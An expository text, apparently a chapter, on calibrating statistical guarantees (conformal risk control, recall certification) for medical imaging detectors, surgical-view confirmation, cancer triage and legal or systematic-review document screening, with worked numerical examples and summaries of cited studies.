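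On 12 of the 1,523 images with a critical finding (0.8%), the set for a critical finding left out "present" although the finding was there. Hui attributes all 12 to "appropriate uncertainty". But a set without "present" is either empty or contains only "absent", and by Hui's count no image had an empty set for a critical finding. The system must therefore have confidently ruled out a finding that was present on each of the 12 images. Most or all of these images probably still reached a specialist because of another finding, but the specialist would have seen a wrong "absent" beside that other finding.

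Hui also converts the 0.8% into 8 potential misses per 1,000 X-rays. Only about half of the images had a critical finding, so the figure should be about 4. Many of these findings were borderline placements, most of which still work adequately, so the count doesn't show how many errors were dangerous.

Hui did not measure how well or how fast radiologists work with the system. Since they would have checked all the images anyway, the possible gain is mostly that they see the 281 flagged as urgent sooner. That gain depends on how many of the flags are right. A better model would probably clear some images. This one's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks images, was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the winner of a competition on the same collection.

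### What newer systems change

A better detector makes fewer false marks at any given recall. Tushar and Lo compared their system, which combines two detectors with two models that estimate malignancy, with a detector of the type Hulsman and colleagues used. On American screening scans, their system reduced candidates from 23.1 to 13.0 per scan and raised recall at one false positive per scan from 61% to 68%. On Chinese scans, candidates fell from 13.9 to 6.7 and recall rose from 66% to 80%. On Portuguese scans, however, recall fell from 52% to 47%, so the shorter list may have left out some nodules.

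AI products already in hospitals may be no better than radiologists at finding nodules. Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, compared two AI systems with two radiologists on routine scans from 102 patients. The AI systems found 80% and 89% of the nodules, with 8.0 and 5.3 false positives per scan. The radiologists found 90% and 94%, with 1.6 and 3.6 false positives per scan. The scans had slices 5 mm thick, which are harder for detectors, and six patients accounted for 39% of the nodules.

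The largest improvement comes from changing the target from all nodules to malignant ones. The many harmless nodules then no longer count as misses, so the system can leave them out. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks only nodules it classifies as malignant. Most of the team work for the system's developer, Median Technologies. At 0.5 false positives per scan, the system found 99.3% of malignant nodules in scans from a large American screening trial, which had also supplied its training data. In an independent group of patients, it found 90.2% at the same rate and 92.6% at one false positive per scan.

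Software can also reduce the burden by clearing whole scans, so that radiologists read only the rest. Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, estimate that this would save up to 79% of the reading in a British trial. The software detected all 31 cancers, but classed one as negative because it was below the size limit. Balbi (2026), in *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening*, estimates a saving of 75% in an Italian trial. Of the scans that the software classed as positive, 6% showed cancer, compared with 13% of those that a human reader classed as positive.

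These systems came without a conformal guarantee, but a hospital could calibrate one to provide it. The loss would be 1 when the software clears a scan that needs referral, and it would be averaged only over scans that need referral. In a European screening trial analysed in *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025), the software would have missed 3 of 102 referrals, compared with 12 for radiologists. If the cases are independent draws, the exact binomial bound for 3 misses in 102 limits the miss rate to about 6.4% with 90% confidence.

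### How a hospital might choose α

The definition of a miss affects the burden more than small changes in α do. A nodule that one radiologist marked and three others did not may not be a nodule at all, so a hospital may not want to accept 265 false marks to avoid missing it. Counting only cancers avoids this problem, but cancers are rare. At α = 0.01, the minimum of 99 calibration cases would all have to be cancers. At the British trial's cancer rate, finding that many would take about 4,000 scans, and each cancer would need a confirmed diagnosis.

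Once the hospital has settled the definition, it can plot recall against false marks and decide how much work one more nodule is worth. If dismissing a false mark takes 3 seconds, going from the fixed cut-off to 90% recall adds about 4 minutes of work per extra nodule in the second collection of Hulsman and colleagues and 13 minutes in the first. These are averages, and the last step takes much longer. Between 89.7% and 90.7% recall in the first collection, each extra nodule takes several hours. An α of 0.15 or a better detector would be more sensible there. The hospital should draw this curve on one batch of scans and calibrate on another, so that the calibration results don't influence its choice of α.

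AI assistance can lead to more follow-up scans as well as longer reading times. In the Seoul trial of 911 healthy adults, radiologists with AI found nodules in 53% of people, compared with 33% without it, and recommended follow-up scans for 15% instead of 7%. Reading took 187 seconds instead of 172, a difference that could be due to chance. After about seven months, nobody in either group had a lung cancer diagnosis, though this is too short to rule out a benefit. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled three older reader studies and found that AI raised radiologists' recall by about 14 percentage points. False positives rose in four of the five older studies that counted them, by up to 1.9 per scan.

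Net benefit is true positives minus false positives, with false positives weighted by their relative harm. AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* describes an experiment that used AI before the radiologist, alongside the radiologist, or as a backup. Only using AI before the radiologist had a higher net benefit than reading without AI.

The threshold is valid only for scans like those in the calibration set, whatever α the hospital chooses. Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, ran a MONAI detector at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on nodules that all four LIDC-IDRI radiologists had marked. The detector found 85% of them with images 1 mm apart but only 72% with images 5 mm apart. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) describes an earlier pilot on 21 scans, in which recall at the same cut-off was only 45% for nodules that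 at least three radiologists had marked. Hulsman and colleagues measured 90% for nodules defined the same way. A hospital therefore has to calibrate on its own scans, with its own image processing, and recalibrate when it changes the slice thickness.

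## Surgical checks and cancer triage: when an average hides the errors

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small incisions, guided by a camera. The complication they fear most is bile duct injury, which usually happens because the surgeon mistakes one structure for another. Guidelines therefore recommend that surgeons establish a "critical view of safety" before they place the first clip. To get this view, they clear away fat and fibrous tissue, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the tissue behind it, and check that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Reviews of surgical videos show that surgeons often believe they have this view when they don't.

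In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu tested software that gives a second opinion at this point. They calibrated it to confirm at most 10% of inadequate views on average. It came close to this target overall but wrongly confirmed about 20% of the views on which experts disagreed.

### How the software confirms a view

A model scores each of the 90 seconds before the first clip. The software confirms the view once the score stays at or above a cut-off for three seconds, and otherwise asks the surgeon to keep checking. A confirmation corresponds to a prediction set containing only "adequate", while a request to keep checking leaves both answers in the set. Raising the cut-off adds "inadequate" to more sets, so the cut-off acts as λ. A false confirmation is a set that leaves out the true answer.

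Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. A view counts as adequate if a majority of the three marked each criterion as met. An inadequate view is "disputed" if one of the three marked all the criteria as met, and "clear" if none did. The 700 videos for training and calibration contained 205 adequate views and 495 inadequate ones (135 disputed and 360 clear).

The standard rule was split conformal prediction, calibrated on the 495 inadequate views. With α = 0.1, it allows at most 48 of them to exceed the cut-off. Xiang and colleagues also calibrated a stricter rule that protects disputed views. They fixed both cut-offs before downloading the labels of 300 test videos.

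| Test videos | Number | Confirmed by the standard rule | Confirmed by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inadequate views | 238 | 25 (10.5%) | 7 (2.9%) |
| Disputed | 39 | 8 (20.5%) | 2 (5.1%) |
| Clear | 199 | 17 (8.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Adequate views, confirmed on time | 62 | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |

Only 39 videos were disputed, so the 95% confidence interval for the standard rule's error rate on them is wide, from 9% to 37%. The rule's error rate was almost the same, 20.7%, on the 135 disputed videos in the development data.

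### Why errors gather in the disputed cases

Suppose 5 of the 20 experts would pass a certain view. A random panel of three passes it by majority 14% of the time. If the panel rejects it, there is a 54% chance that the view is disputed, meaning that exactly one member would have passed it. The table gives the same two probabilities for other views.

| Experts out of 20 who would pass the view | Chance that the panel passes it | Chance that it is disputed if the panel rejects it |
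|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15% |
| 5 | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 15 | 86% | 94% |

The two probabilities rise together because a model that has learned to recognise what experts look for gives high scores to views that many of them would pass. The rejected views with the highest scores are therefore mostly disputed ones, and these are the views that an average limit allows the software to confirm.

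Xiang and colleagues prove this assuming that panels are random draws and that the video determines how many experts would pass it. Among all rules with the same overall rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the largest number of adequate views also confirms the largest number of disputed ones. They also prove that if a model's scores become less noisy, its error rate on disputed views rises or stays the same, because the overall rate is fixed and fewer errors on clear views allow more on disputed ones. If 27% of inadequate views are disputed and the overall rate is 10%, halving the error rate on clear views from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed views from 21% to 29%.

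The evidence that better models do worse on disputed views is weaker than the evidence that errors are concentrated there. Across eleven versions of the model, accuracy and errors on disputed views had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, a less accurate second model confirmed 12 of the 39 disputed views, while the main model confirmed 8.

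According to a statistical model fitted to the votes, a majority of all 20 experts would also reject 56% of the disputed views that software of this accuracy confirms. In the remaining cases, the software agrees with the wider pool of experts, so it is perhaps not at fault when a panel of three rejects the view. An ideal recogniser would have only 23% of its disputed confirmations rejected by the majority, so this defence becomes stronger as the software improves. These shares depend on the fitted model because three votes per video are too few to determine them directly.

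### What it costs to protect the disputed cases

The stricter rule uses Learn then Test. It starts from a high cut-off and lowers it as long as exact binomial tests with δ = 0.1 support an error rate of at most 10% in every group. The groups are all inadequate views, the disputed ones, and six sets of videos defined by device maker or country. Another test, which must also pass, limits confirmations that come before the view is visible. With 135 disputed videos, the rule allows at most 8 false confirmations among them, or 5.9%.

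The same cut-off applies to all videos, so nobody in the operating theatre has to know whether experts would disagree about the view. The disputed labels are needed only for calibration. But in the development data, adding the limit for disputed views reduced on-time confirmations from 33% to 11%.

Two less strict remedies offered less protection. The first calibrated each group in expectation and used the highest cut-off. It confirmed 11 of the 62 adequate test views on time, compared with 6 under the stricter rule, and both confirmed the same 2 disputed views. In repeated calibrations on resampled data, however, it exceeded at least one limit 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the stricter rule. The second remedy kept a single average but counted errors on disputed views 5 or 11 times as heavily as errors on clear ones. The error rate on disputed views stayed at 16–19%.

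Strictly, the guarantee doesn't cover these test videos, because videos from one hospital are not independent and only 16% of the inadequate test views were disputed, compared with 27% in the calibration data. About half of the confirmations under either rule were wrong (7 of 15 under the stricter one), because neither rule limits the false discovery rate. No surgeon used the software in the study, so its effect on operations is unknown.

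### Guarantees for groups and for individual patients

Suppose that 80% of a clinic's patients are routine cases and 20% are unusual ones. If the prediction sets miss the diagnosis for 5% of the routine patients and 30% of the unusual ones, the average miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. This satisfies a guarantee of α = 10%, but an unusual patient faces three times that risk. In the worst case, all the misses fall in one group, and that group's miss rate is α divided by its share of the patients. For the unusual patients, this is 10% / 20% = 50%.

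Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them:

P( set contains Y | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions. If X includes continuous measurements such as weight and blood values, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, so the data cannot rule out a sudden change in outcomes at exactly this x. To be safe even in that case, a set must contain almost every outcome, and for numerical outcomes its expected length is infinite. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes removes the obstacle, but the guarantee then typically holds only in the limit of large samples.

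A weaker goal is a miss rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A clinic can achieve this by calibrating for an overall miss rate of 0.5%, since even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is too broad because it includes arbitrary groups of patients with nothing in common. Later work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), relaxes the individual guarantee in other ways.

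The problem is manageable if the user names the groups in advance. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that running conformal risk control separately in each of several non-overlapping groups keeps the average risk in each at or below its target. The usual minimum of B/α − 1 calibration cases then applies to each group. They also prove that with fewer cases, any deterministic method that is valid for all exchangeable data and uses only the group's own cases must return the largest threshold, even when all the calibration losses are zero.

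Each additional yes/no trait doubles the number of groups, so six traits divide patients into 64. These groups need at least 576 calibration cases in total at α = 0.1 and 6,336 at α = 0.01, even if the cases are spread evenly. The exact binomial bound requires 22 cases per group at α = δ = 0.1, or 1,408 in total. A hospital can instead calibrate one overlapping group for each trait and give each patient the largest threshold among their groups. Every group's guarantee still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

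Adaptive methods vary the sets from case to case without requiring the user to name groups. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) marks the highest-scoring pixels in a polyp image until they account for a calibrated share of the image's total predicted probability. Its best version also corrects the probabilities and uses separate thresholds for images with different totals. The total stands in for polyp size, which is unknown until someone outlines the polyp.

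At α = 0.10, this version found 90.8% of polyp pixels on average, compared with 90.0% for ordinary conformal risk control. The average distance between an image's share of found pixels and the 90% target fell from 0.157 to 0.101, but this measure counts an image as 0.10 away from the target even when the method finds the whole polyp. The standard deviation of the shares, which fell from 0.251 to 0.158, is better evidence that the method treats images more evenly.

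Adaptive methods give small groups little formal protection. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues use a method that equalises the estimated loss across images. They prove that a group's risk exceeds the common level by at most the root-mean-square estimation error divided by the square root of the group's share of the images. With an error of 0.02, the excess can be up to 0.04 for a group that makes up a quarter of the images, and up to 0.2 for a group that makes up 1%.

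### Lung-cancer triage with 28 deaths

In medical triage, the group that matters most is often small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied patients with non-small-cell lung cancer in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. The event to predict was death within 24 months, so the errors below are missed deaths, not missed cancers. If a patient's prediction set contains only "no event", the system releases the patient without review. All other patients go to a human reviewer.

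Li and colleagues trained two models on a public cohort of 420 patients, 59.8% of whom died within 24 months. One model used clinical data and the other used features of the scans. They then applied both to a second public cohort of 211 patients. After they excluded incomplete records and patients without a known outcome, 123 patients remained, of whom 28 (22.8%) died.

A model trained where deaths are common overestimates risk where they are rarer. Li and colleagues therefore shifted all predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that their average matched the new death rate. If the shift multiplies the odds by 0.2, for example, a predicted risk of 60% becomes 23%.

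They used 31 patients of the second cohort for this correction, another 31 to calibrate the thresholds, and the remaining 61 for testing. The table shows averages over 200 random splits with α = 0.10. The pooled rule uses one threshold for both outcomes, and the other calibrates each outcome separately.

| Rule | Clinical model: sent to review | Clinical model: share of deaths released | Scan model: sent to review | Scan model: share of deaths released |
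|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

With the clinical model, the correction cut reviews by more than half, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system released 39% of the patients who later died, or about 9 in every 100 of all patients. The overall miss rate was also 9%, so nearly all the errors were missed deaths. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows an overall miss rate of 10%. When deaths make up 22.8% of cases, up to 44% of them can be missed within that limit.

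The scan model released about 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction. The pooled threshold is therefore a more general problem than the correction, whose danger Li and colleagues stress. The correction only exposed that problem in the clinical model.

Separate thresholds protect the patients who die, but mostly by sending nearly everyone to review. At α = 0.10, the calibration set must include at least nine deaths before the rule can release anyone from review. The 31 calibration patients included seven deaths on average, and fewer than nine in 77% of splits. At this death rate, a hospital would need 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths, and 72 for a 99% chance.

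More calibration data would help only up to a point. With 61 calibration patients, the clinical model almost always had enough deaths for calibration, but 85% of patients still went to review, and the system released 6.6% of the deaths. The model itself is probably the remaining obstacle, since its area under the ROC curve was only 0.69. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 28 deaths had to cover correction, calibration and testing, and every split reused the same patients.

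### When the calibration data come from a different population

Li and colleagues could calibrate on the second cohort because its outcomes were already known. A hospital starting now would have to wait two years for its own patients' outcomes, or calibrate on earlier patients from a different population.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and a given kind of patient has the same chance of each outcome as before, weighting can restore the guarantee. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, the probability density of x among new patients divided by its density among calibration patients. For a new patient with input x, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smallest λ for which

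( Σ w(Xᵢ) Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) B ) / ( Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x) ) ≤ α

In the ordinary proof, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Here, the probability that it is a given case is proportional to that case's weight. The rest of the proof is the same.

Suppose 80 calibration scans come from an old scanner and 20 from a new one, but future scans will come equally from both. Each old-scanner scan then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each new-scanner scan gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At some λ, the average loss is 0.04 on the old scanner and 0.16 on the new one. The unweighted rule gives (6.4 + 1)/101 = 0.073, which is below the target of 0.1, so it accepts this λ. For a new-scanner case, the weighted rule gives (10 + 2.5)/102.5 = 0.122, which is above the target, so it requires a larger λ.

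The weights are rarely known exactly, but unlabelled cases from the new population are enough to estimate them. A change in the death rate is harder to handle, because the weight then depends on the new patient's unknown outcome. Methods for this situation usually assume that patients with the same outcome look alike in both populations. One such method, applied to the scan model in the triage audit, sent 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of the patients who died.

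If nobody knows how the data have changed, the ordinary rule still has the total variation bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues:

α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)

where Zᵢ is the i-th calibration case and Zₙ₊₁ the new one. The proof compares the real calibration cases with imaginary ones from the new distribution, for which the guarantee holds. Replacing each real case with an imaginary one changes the expected loss by at most B times the distance between their distributions, and these changes add up.

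When the distance is large, a few calibration points make the bound vacuous. The death rates of the two lung-cancer cohorts alone imply a distance of at least 0.37, so with α = 0.1 and B = 1, three calibration patients from the first cohort push the bound above 1.

The sum is unnecessary if the calibration cases are drawn independently from a single old distribution. The threshold depends only on those cases, so only the new case's distribution has to be changed, and the risk is at most α + B × d for any n. For the two cohorts, this upper bound is still at least 0.47.

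If the calibration cases themselves come from changing distributions, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) replaces the sum of distances with a weighted average. The user fixes the weights in advance and can, for instance, give older cases less weight. Each distance now measures how much swapping a calibration case with the new one changes the distribution of the whole data set. For independent cases, this is at most twice the distance between the two cases' distributions. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs at a distance of 0.001 each, the bound then adds at most 0.002 to α instead of 1.

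### Adjusting the threshold after each case

A third approach makes no assumption about how the data change, but requires the true answer after each case. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, raise λ when the loss was above the target and lower it otherwise. They extended a rule that Gibbs and Candès had proposed in 2021 for coverage. After case t with loss Lₜ, the new threshold is

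λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(Lₜ − α)

where γ is a fixed step size. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.045 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.005, so one complete miss offsets nine cases without any loss.

Adding up this equation over T cases gives the long-run average, because all the thresholds between the first and the last cancel:

λ_T₊₁ − λ₁ = γ × Σ (Lₜ − α)

Dividing by γT gives

average loss − α = (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁) / (γT)

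The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, provided that λ stays within fixed limits. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and the set contains everything when λ is above 1 and nothing when it is below 0. Then λ falls whenever it is above 1, because the loss is below the target α, and rises whenever it is below 0, because the loss is above α. λ can therefore overshoot either limit by no more than one step, and the average loss is within (1 + γ)/(γT) of α. For γ = 0.05, this bound is 0.021 after 1,000 cases and 0.0021 after 10,000.

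The argument also holds if an adversary chooses the data, and it doesn't require the loss to be monotone between the two extremes. But it guarantees only an average over time, which a system could meet by returning every candidate for nine cases and none for the tenth. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) notes that when a method weights past cases by their relevance to the current one, the long-run bound is the same for any weights, so meeting it is no evidence that the weights are good.

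Feldman and colleagues tested their method on estimating distances in road images, where the loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the predicted range. Across 2,000 images, the ranges contained the true distance for 80.00% of pixels, exactly the target. The ranges averaged 18 metres wide, which makes them of limited use to a car that has to avoid nearby objects.

For lung-cancer triage, each update would have to wait two years for the outcome. In other settings the true answer never arrives, because nobody examines the items the model left out. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adapts the update to late answers and a limited capacity for handling them. The method multiplies each update by a weight, which is zero for answers that arrive after a maximum delay. Its limit on how far the threshold can drift holds only on average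 over the random delays, and loosens as the delays grow.

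## Document review: certifying what reviewers never see

In a lawsuit, one side can demand all the documents relevant to an issue, and the other side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for them. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a medical question among thousands of abstracts. In both cases, software selects documents and people read them. The people in charge then have to defend a claim about recall, such as "we found at least 80% of the relevant documents", although nobody has read the documents the software didn't select.

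Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to recall. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes an early study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Across 51 requests, they had found about 20% on average. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they would not have been able to tell from those documents that they had missed most of the relevant ones.

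### When to stop reading

In technology-assisted review, a model selects a batch of documents, typically a few hundred, and reviewers label each one as relevant or not. The model learns from the labels and selects the next batch. In a one-phase review, the cycle repeats until the team decides to stop. In a two-phase review, training ends earlier, and a second team reads every document that the model scores above a cut-off.

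To stop at the right time, the team needs to know its recall. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, examine a common solution. Before the review, experts label a random sample of the collection for relevance. After each batch, the team checks what share of the relevant documents in the sample the review has found, and it stops once that share reaches the target.

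This check is unbiased if the team runs it once, at a moment chosen in advance, but biased if the team repeats it until it succeeds. The team then always stops just after finding a sampled relevant document, when the estimate has just jumped. Suppose the sample contains 30 relevant documents and the target is 80%, so the team stops on finding the 24th. The 30 documents divide all the relevant ones, in the order the review finds them, into 31 stretches of equal average length. The team stops after 24 stretches, so its actual recall averages 24/31, or 77%. In a large collection, it is below 80% about 61% of the time.

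Under split conformal prediction, the review would continue until it found the 25th sampled document, because 0.8 × 31 is 24.8, and average recall would be 25/31, or 81%. Lewis and colleagues propose two rules. One also stops at the 25th document, and the other stops at the 28th and gives 95% confidence. Under the second rule, the review can stop too early only if at least 28 of the 30 sampled documents are among the first 80% of relevant documents it finds. The probability of this is 4.4%, but stopping at the 27th document would raise it to 12%. The team can check its progress as often as it likes because it fixed the number 28 in advance.

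The table shows how many sampled documents the review must find for 80% recall with 95% confidence. The last column applies when 1% of the collection is relevant.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Average recall at that point | Random documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

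A small sample takes little work to label but makes the review overshoot its target. Overshooting can add many documents to the review because the last relevant ones are usually far apart in the ranking. In one test on news articles, the highest cost over 100 random samples was 14 times as large when the samples contained 14 relevant documents as when they contained 30. A litigant may also not want to give an opponent more documents than the law requires.

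Many teams instead sample the documents they have not read. If none is relevant, they stop. Otherwise they use the sample as training data, continue the review and later draw another sample. Lewis and colleagues point out the same fault in this method. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 299 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. If the team draws ten such samples while the share stays at 1%, at least one will contain no relevant documents about 40% of the time. This matters because courts have sanctioned parties that missed their stated targets.

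### Why someone must read excluded documents

Drawing a single sample of unread documents after the review has ended avoids this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that some sample of unread documents is necessary. Suppose reviewers label every candidate and nothing else, and there are two possible collections with the same candidates and labels. In the first, no excluded document is relevant, and in the second, all of them are. The reviewers see the same data in both cases, so any method gives the same bound on the number of misses. To be valid for the second collection, this bound must be as large as the whole excluded pool, with at least the stated confidence.

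The argument rules out only guarantees that need no further assumptions. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimate recall by adding up the model's predicted probabilities for the unread documents. This requires no extra labels, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities.

A second theorem gives the minimum number of excluded documents that someone has to label. Let N₀ be the number of excluded documents and m the number of misses to rule out. If m or more are missing, the audit may wrongly pass the review with probability at most δ. If none are missing, it may withhold the pass with probability at most β. The average number of excluded documents labelled, when none are missing, is then at least

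(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

To see why, suppose m relevant documents are hidden at random among the N₀ excluded documents. An auditor who reads T excluded documents finds none of the hidden ones with probability at least 1 − mT/N₀. The auditor then sees the same labels as if no relevant documents had been excluded, and so reaches the same conclusion. The auditor passes a collection with no relevant documents excluded with probability at least 1 − β, and therefore passes the one with hidden documents with probability at least 1 − β − mT/N₀. This probability must be at most δ, which gives the bound. The argument also holds if the auditor chooses each document based on earlier labels or reads every candidate as well.

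Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and reviewers read 10,000 of them, leaving N₀ = 90,000 unread. With β = δ = 0.05, ruling out 900 misses takes at least 90 labels on average. A simple random sample of about 300 documents is enough if none of them is relevant, so a better design can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of little more than three. Ruling out even one miss takes at least 81,000 labels on average, or 90% of the unread documents.

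If at least 1% of the excluded documents are relevant, the probability that a random sample of 299 contains no relevant documents is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If reviewers find none in such a sample, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the excluded documents are relevant. A bound of 5% requires a sample of 59 documents, and a bound of 0.5% requires 598. These sample sizes hardly depend on how many documents were excluded.

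### Few misses can still mean poor recall

A 1% bound on the share of excluded documents that are relevant may allow very low recall if relevant documents are rare. For example, if 1% of a collection is relevant and the missed documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could be as low as 50%.

In the example, suppose the reviewers found 900 relevant documents among the 10,000 they read. If a sample of 299 from the other 90,000 contains no relevant documents, there could still be up to 900 misses, so the sample supports a recall of only 50%. Higher recall targets require much larger samples.

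| Recall to certify | Misses allowed | Clean random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 299 |
| 80% | 225 | 1,186 |
| 90% | 100 | 2,631 |
| 95% | 47 | 5,446 |

Good reviews can also fail these audits. If the true recall is 90%, the pool still contains 100 relevant documents, and a sample of 1,186 will include at least one of them about three times in four. The team would then be unable to certify 80% recall, even though it had achieved 90%. An audit that allows a few relevant documents in the sample fails good reviews less often, but it needs a larger sample for the same bound.

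If nobody has read all the candidates, the number of relevant ones among them is also uncertain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as candidates. If a sample of 300 from the other 70,000 contains no relevant sentences, the upper bound on misses is 853. If 100 of 500 sampled candidates are relevant, the lower bound on relevant candidates is 4,983. Together, these bounds give a recall of at least 85.3% with 95% confidence. One relevant sentence in the first sample would raise the bound on misses to 1,287 and lower the certified recall to about 79%.

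An audit can also help to choose a cut-off, provided the team lists the options in advance. In another example, three search rules send 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection to reviewers, and for each rule a sample of 300 excluded items contains no relevant ones. After a Bonferroni correction, the upper bounds on the share of the collection that is relevant but excluded are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84%. With a target of 1%, the second and third rules pass, and the team would choose the second because it sends fewer items to reviewers.

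If no rule passes, the team may study the misses and design a better rule, but it then needs a newly labeled sample to certify that rule. A good result on the old sample would prove little, because the team used that sample to design the rule.

Auditors can miss relevant documents too. If they recognise at least 80% of the relevant documents they read, the team has to divide its bound on the relevant share of the excluded pool by 0.8, so a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%. The team needs evidence for the 80%, for instance from a second reading by experts.

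### Labels that come only from earlier candidates

Organisations often calibrate the next model on labels from past reviews, which mostly cover documents that earlier software selected. This makes recall look better than it is, as happens when scans are labelled only where an earlier model had marked spots.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 relevant documents, and an old search found 600 of them. A new model finds 95% of these 600 but only half of the other 400, which nobody has labelled. Its measured recall is 95%, but its true recall is 77% (770 of 1,000). If the team calibrates the new model on the old labels with conformal risk control, the guarantee applies to the kind of documents the old search could find, and more labels of the same kind would not extend it to the rest.

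Research collections also have this weakness, because their makers usually label only the pooled top results of many search systems. Cormack and Grossman note that these labels are incomplete but that, according to earlier studies, rankings of search systems based on them are still stable. The labels can therefore be good enough to choose between two models but inadequate for certifying the recall of either. Labeling a random sample from outside the pool would give an estimate of how many relevant documents are missing.

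### One collection or many

An audit of the excluded pool certifies one review of one collection. Conformal risk control can instead set a threshold from past collections, so nobody has to label a sample of the new one, but it provides a different guarantee.

*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues) applies conformal risk control to search engines. Each calibration case is a query with all its candidate documents, and the loss is again the share of relevant documents left out. The guarantee applies to the average loss over future queries, which suits a search engine that answers many similar queries.

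For systematic reviews, the corresponding unit is a whole review. Abstracts from one review share a topic and inclusion criteria, so they are not independent, and 100,000 abstracts from 20 reviews count as 20 cases. Guaranteeing an average recall of 95% therefore requires at least 19 fully labelled past reviews. With 59 reviews, the shares of relevant abstracts missed in each review may add up to at most 2.

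The new review must also be exchangeable with the old ones, which is doubtful when its topic is new. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), the same language-model method found 54% of the relevant studies in one review and 95% in another. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) likewise describes performance as highly sensitive to the review's characteristics. Variation alone does not break the guarantee, but a team can't rely on the guarantee if it calibrates on easy reviews and then starts a hard one.

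Even when the guarantee on the average holds, a single review can have a bad result. Cormack and Grossman remark that a lawyer or researcher whose own search fails is unlikely to be consoled by a tool that works well on average. One remedy is to limit the share of cases with recall below a target, as the photo archive could. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) does this for database queries with Learn then Test, which was chosen to give a high-probability guarantee. Even with such a limit, recall for a new query or review can still fall below the target.

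For a single important review, it is probably most sensible to use past reviews to choose a threshold that is likely to work, then audit the excluded documents to test the result. The audit is valid however the team chose the threshold, even if the new collection doesn't resemble the old ones.

### When recall is not the goal

A medical review gathers studies to answer a question, whereas a court order may concern the documents themselves. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop when the studies found so far show clearly enough whether a diagnostic test is better than a chosen standard. They tested this on 135 outcomes from published reviews. When the question was whether the test detects more than 75% of patients with the disease, their better rule stopped at an average recall of 42% but still reached the conclusion supported by the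 full evidence in 93% of cases.

The new rule left 74% of the documents unread, but so did an older rule of thumb that stops when relevant documents become scarce. The older rule found 91% of the relevant studies and agreed with the full evidence in 98% of cases. For a second question, about false alarms, the new rule left more documents unread (85% against 75%) but agreed with the full evidence slightly less often (97% against 99%).

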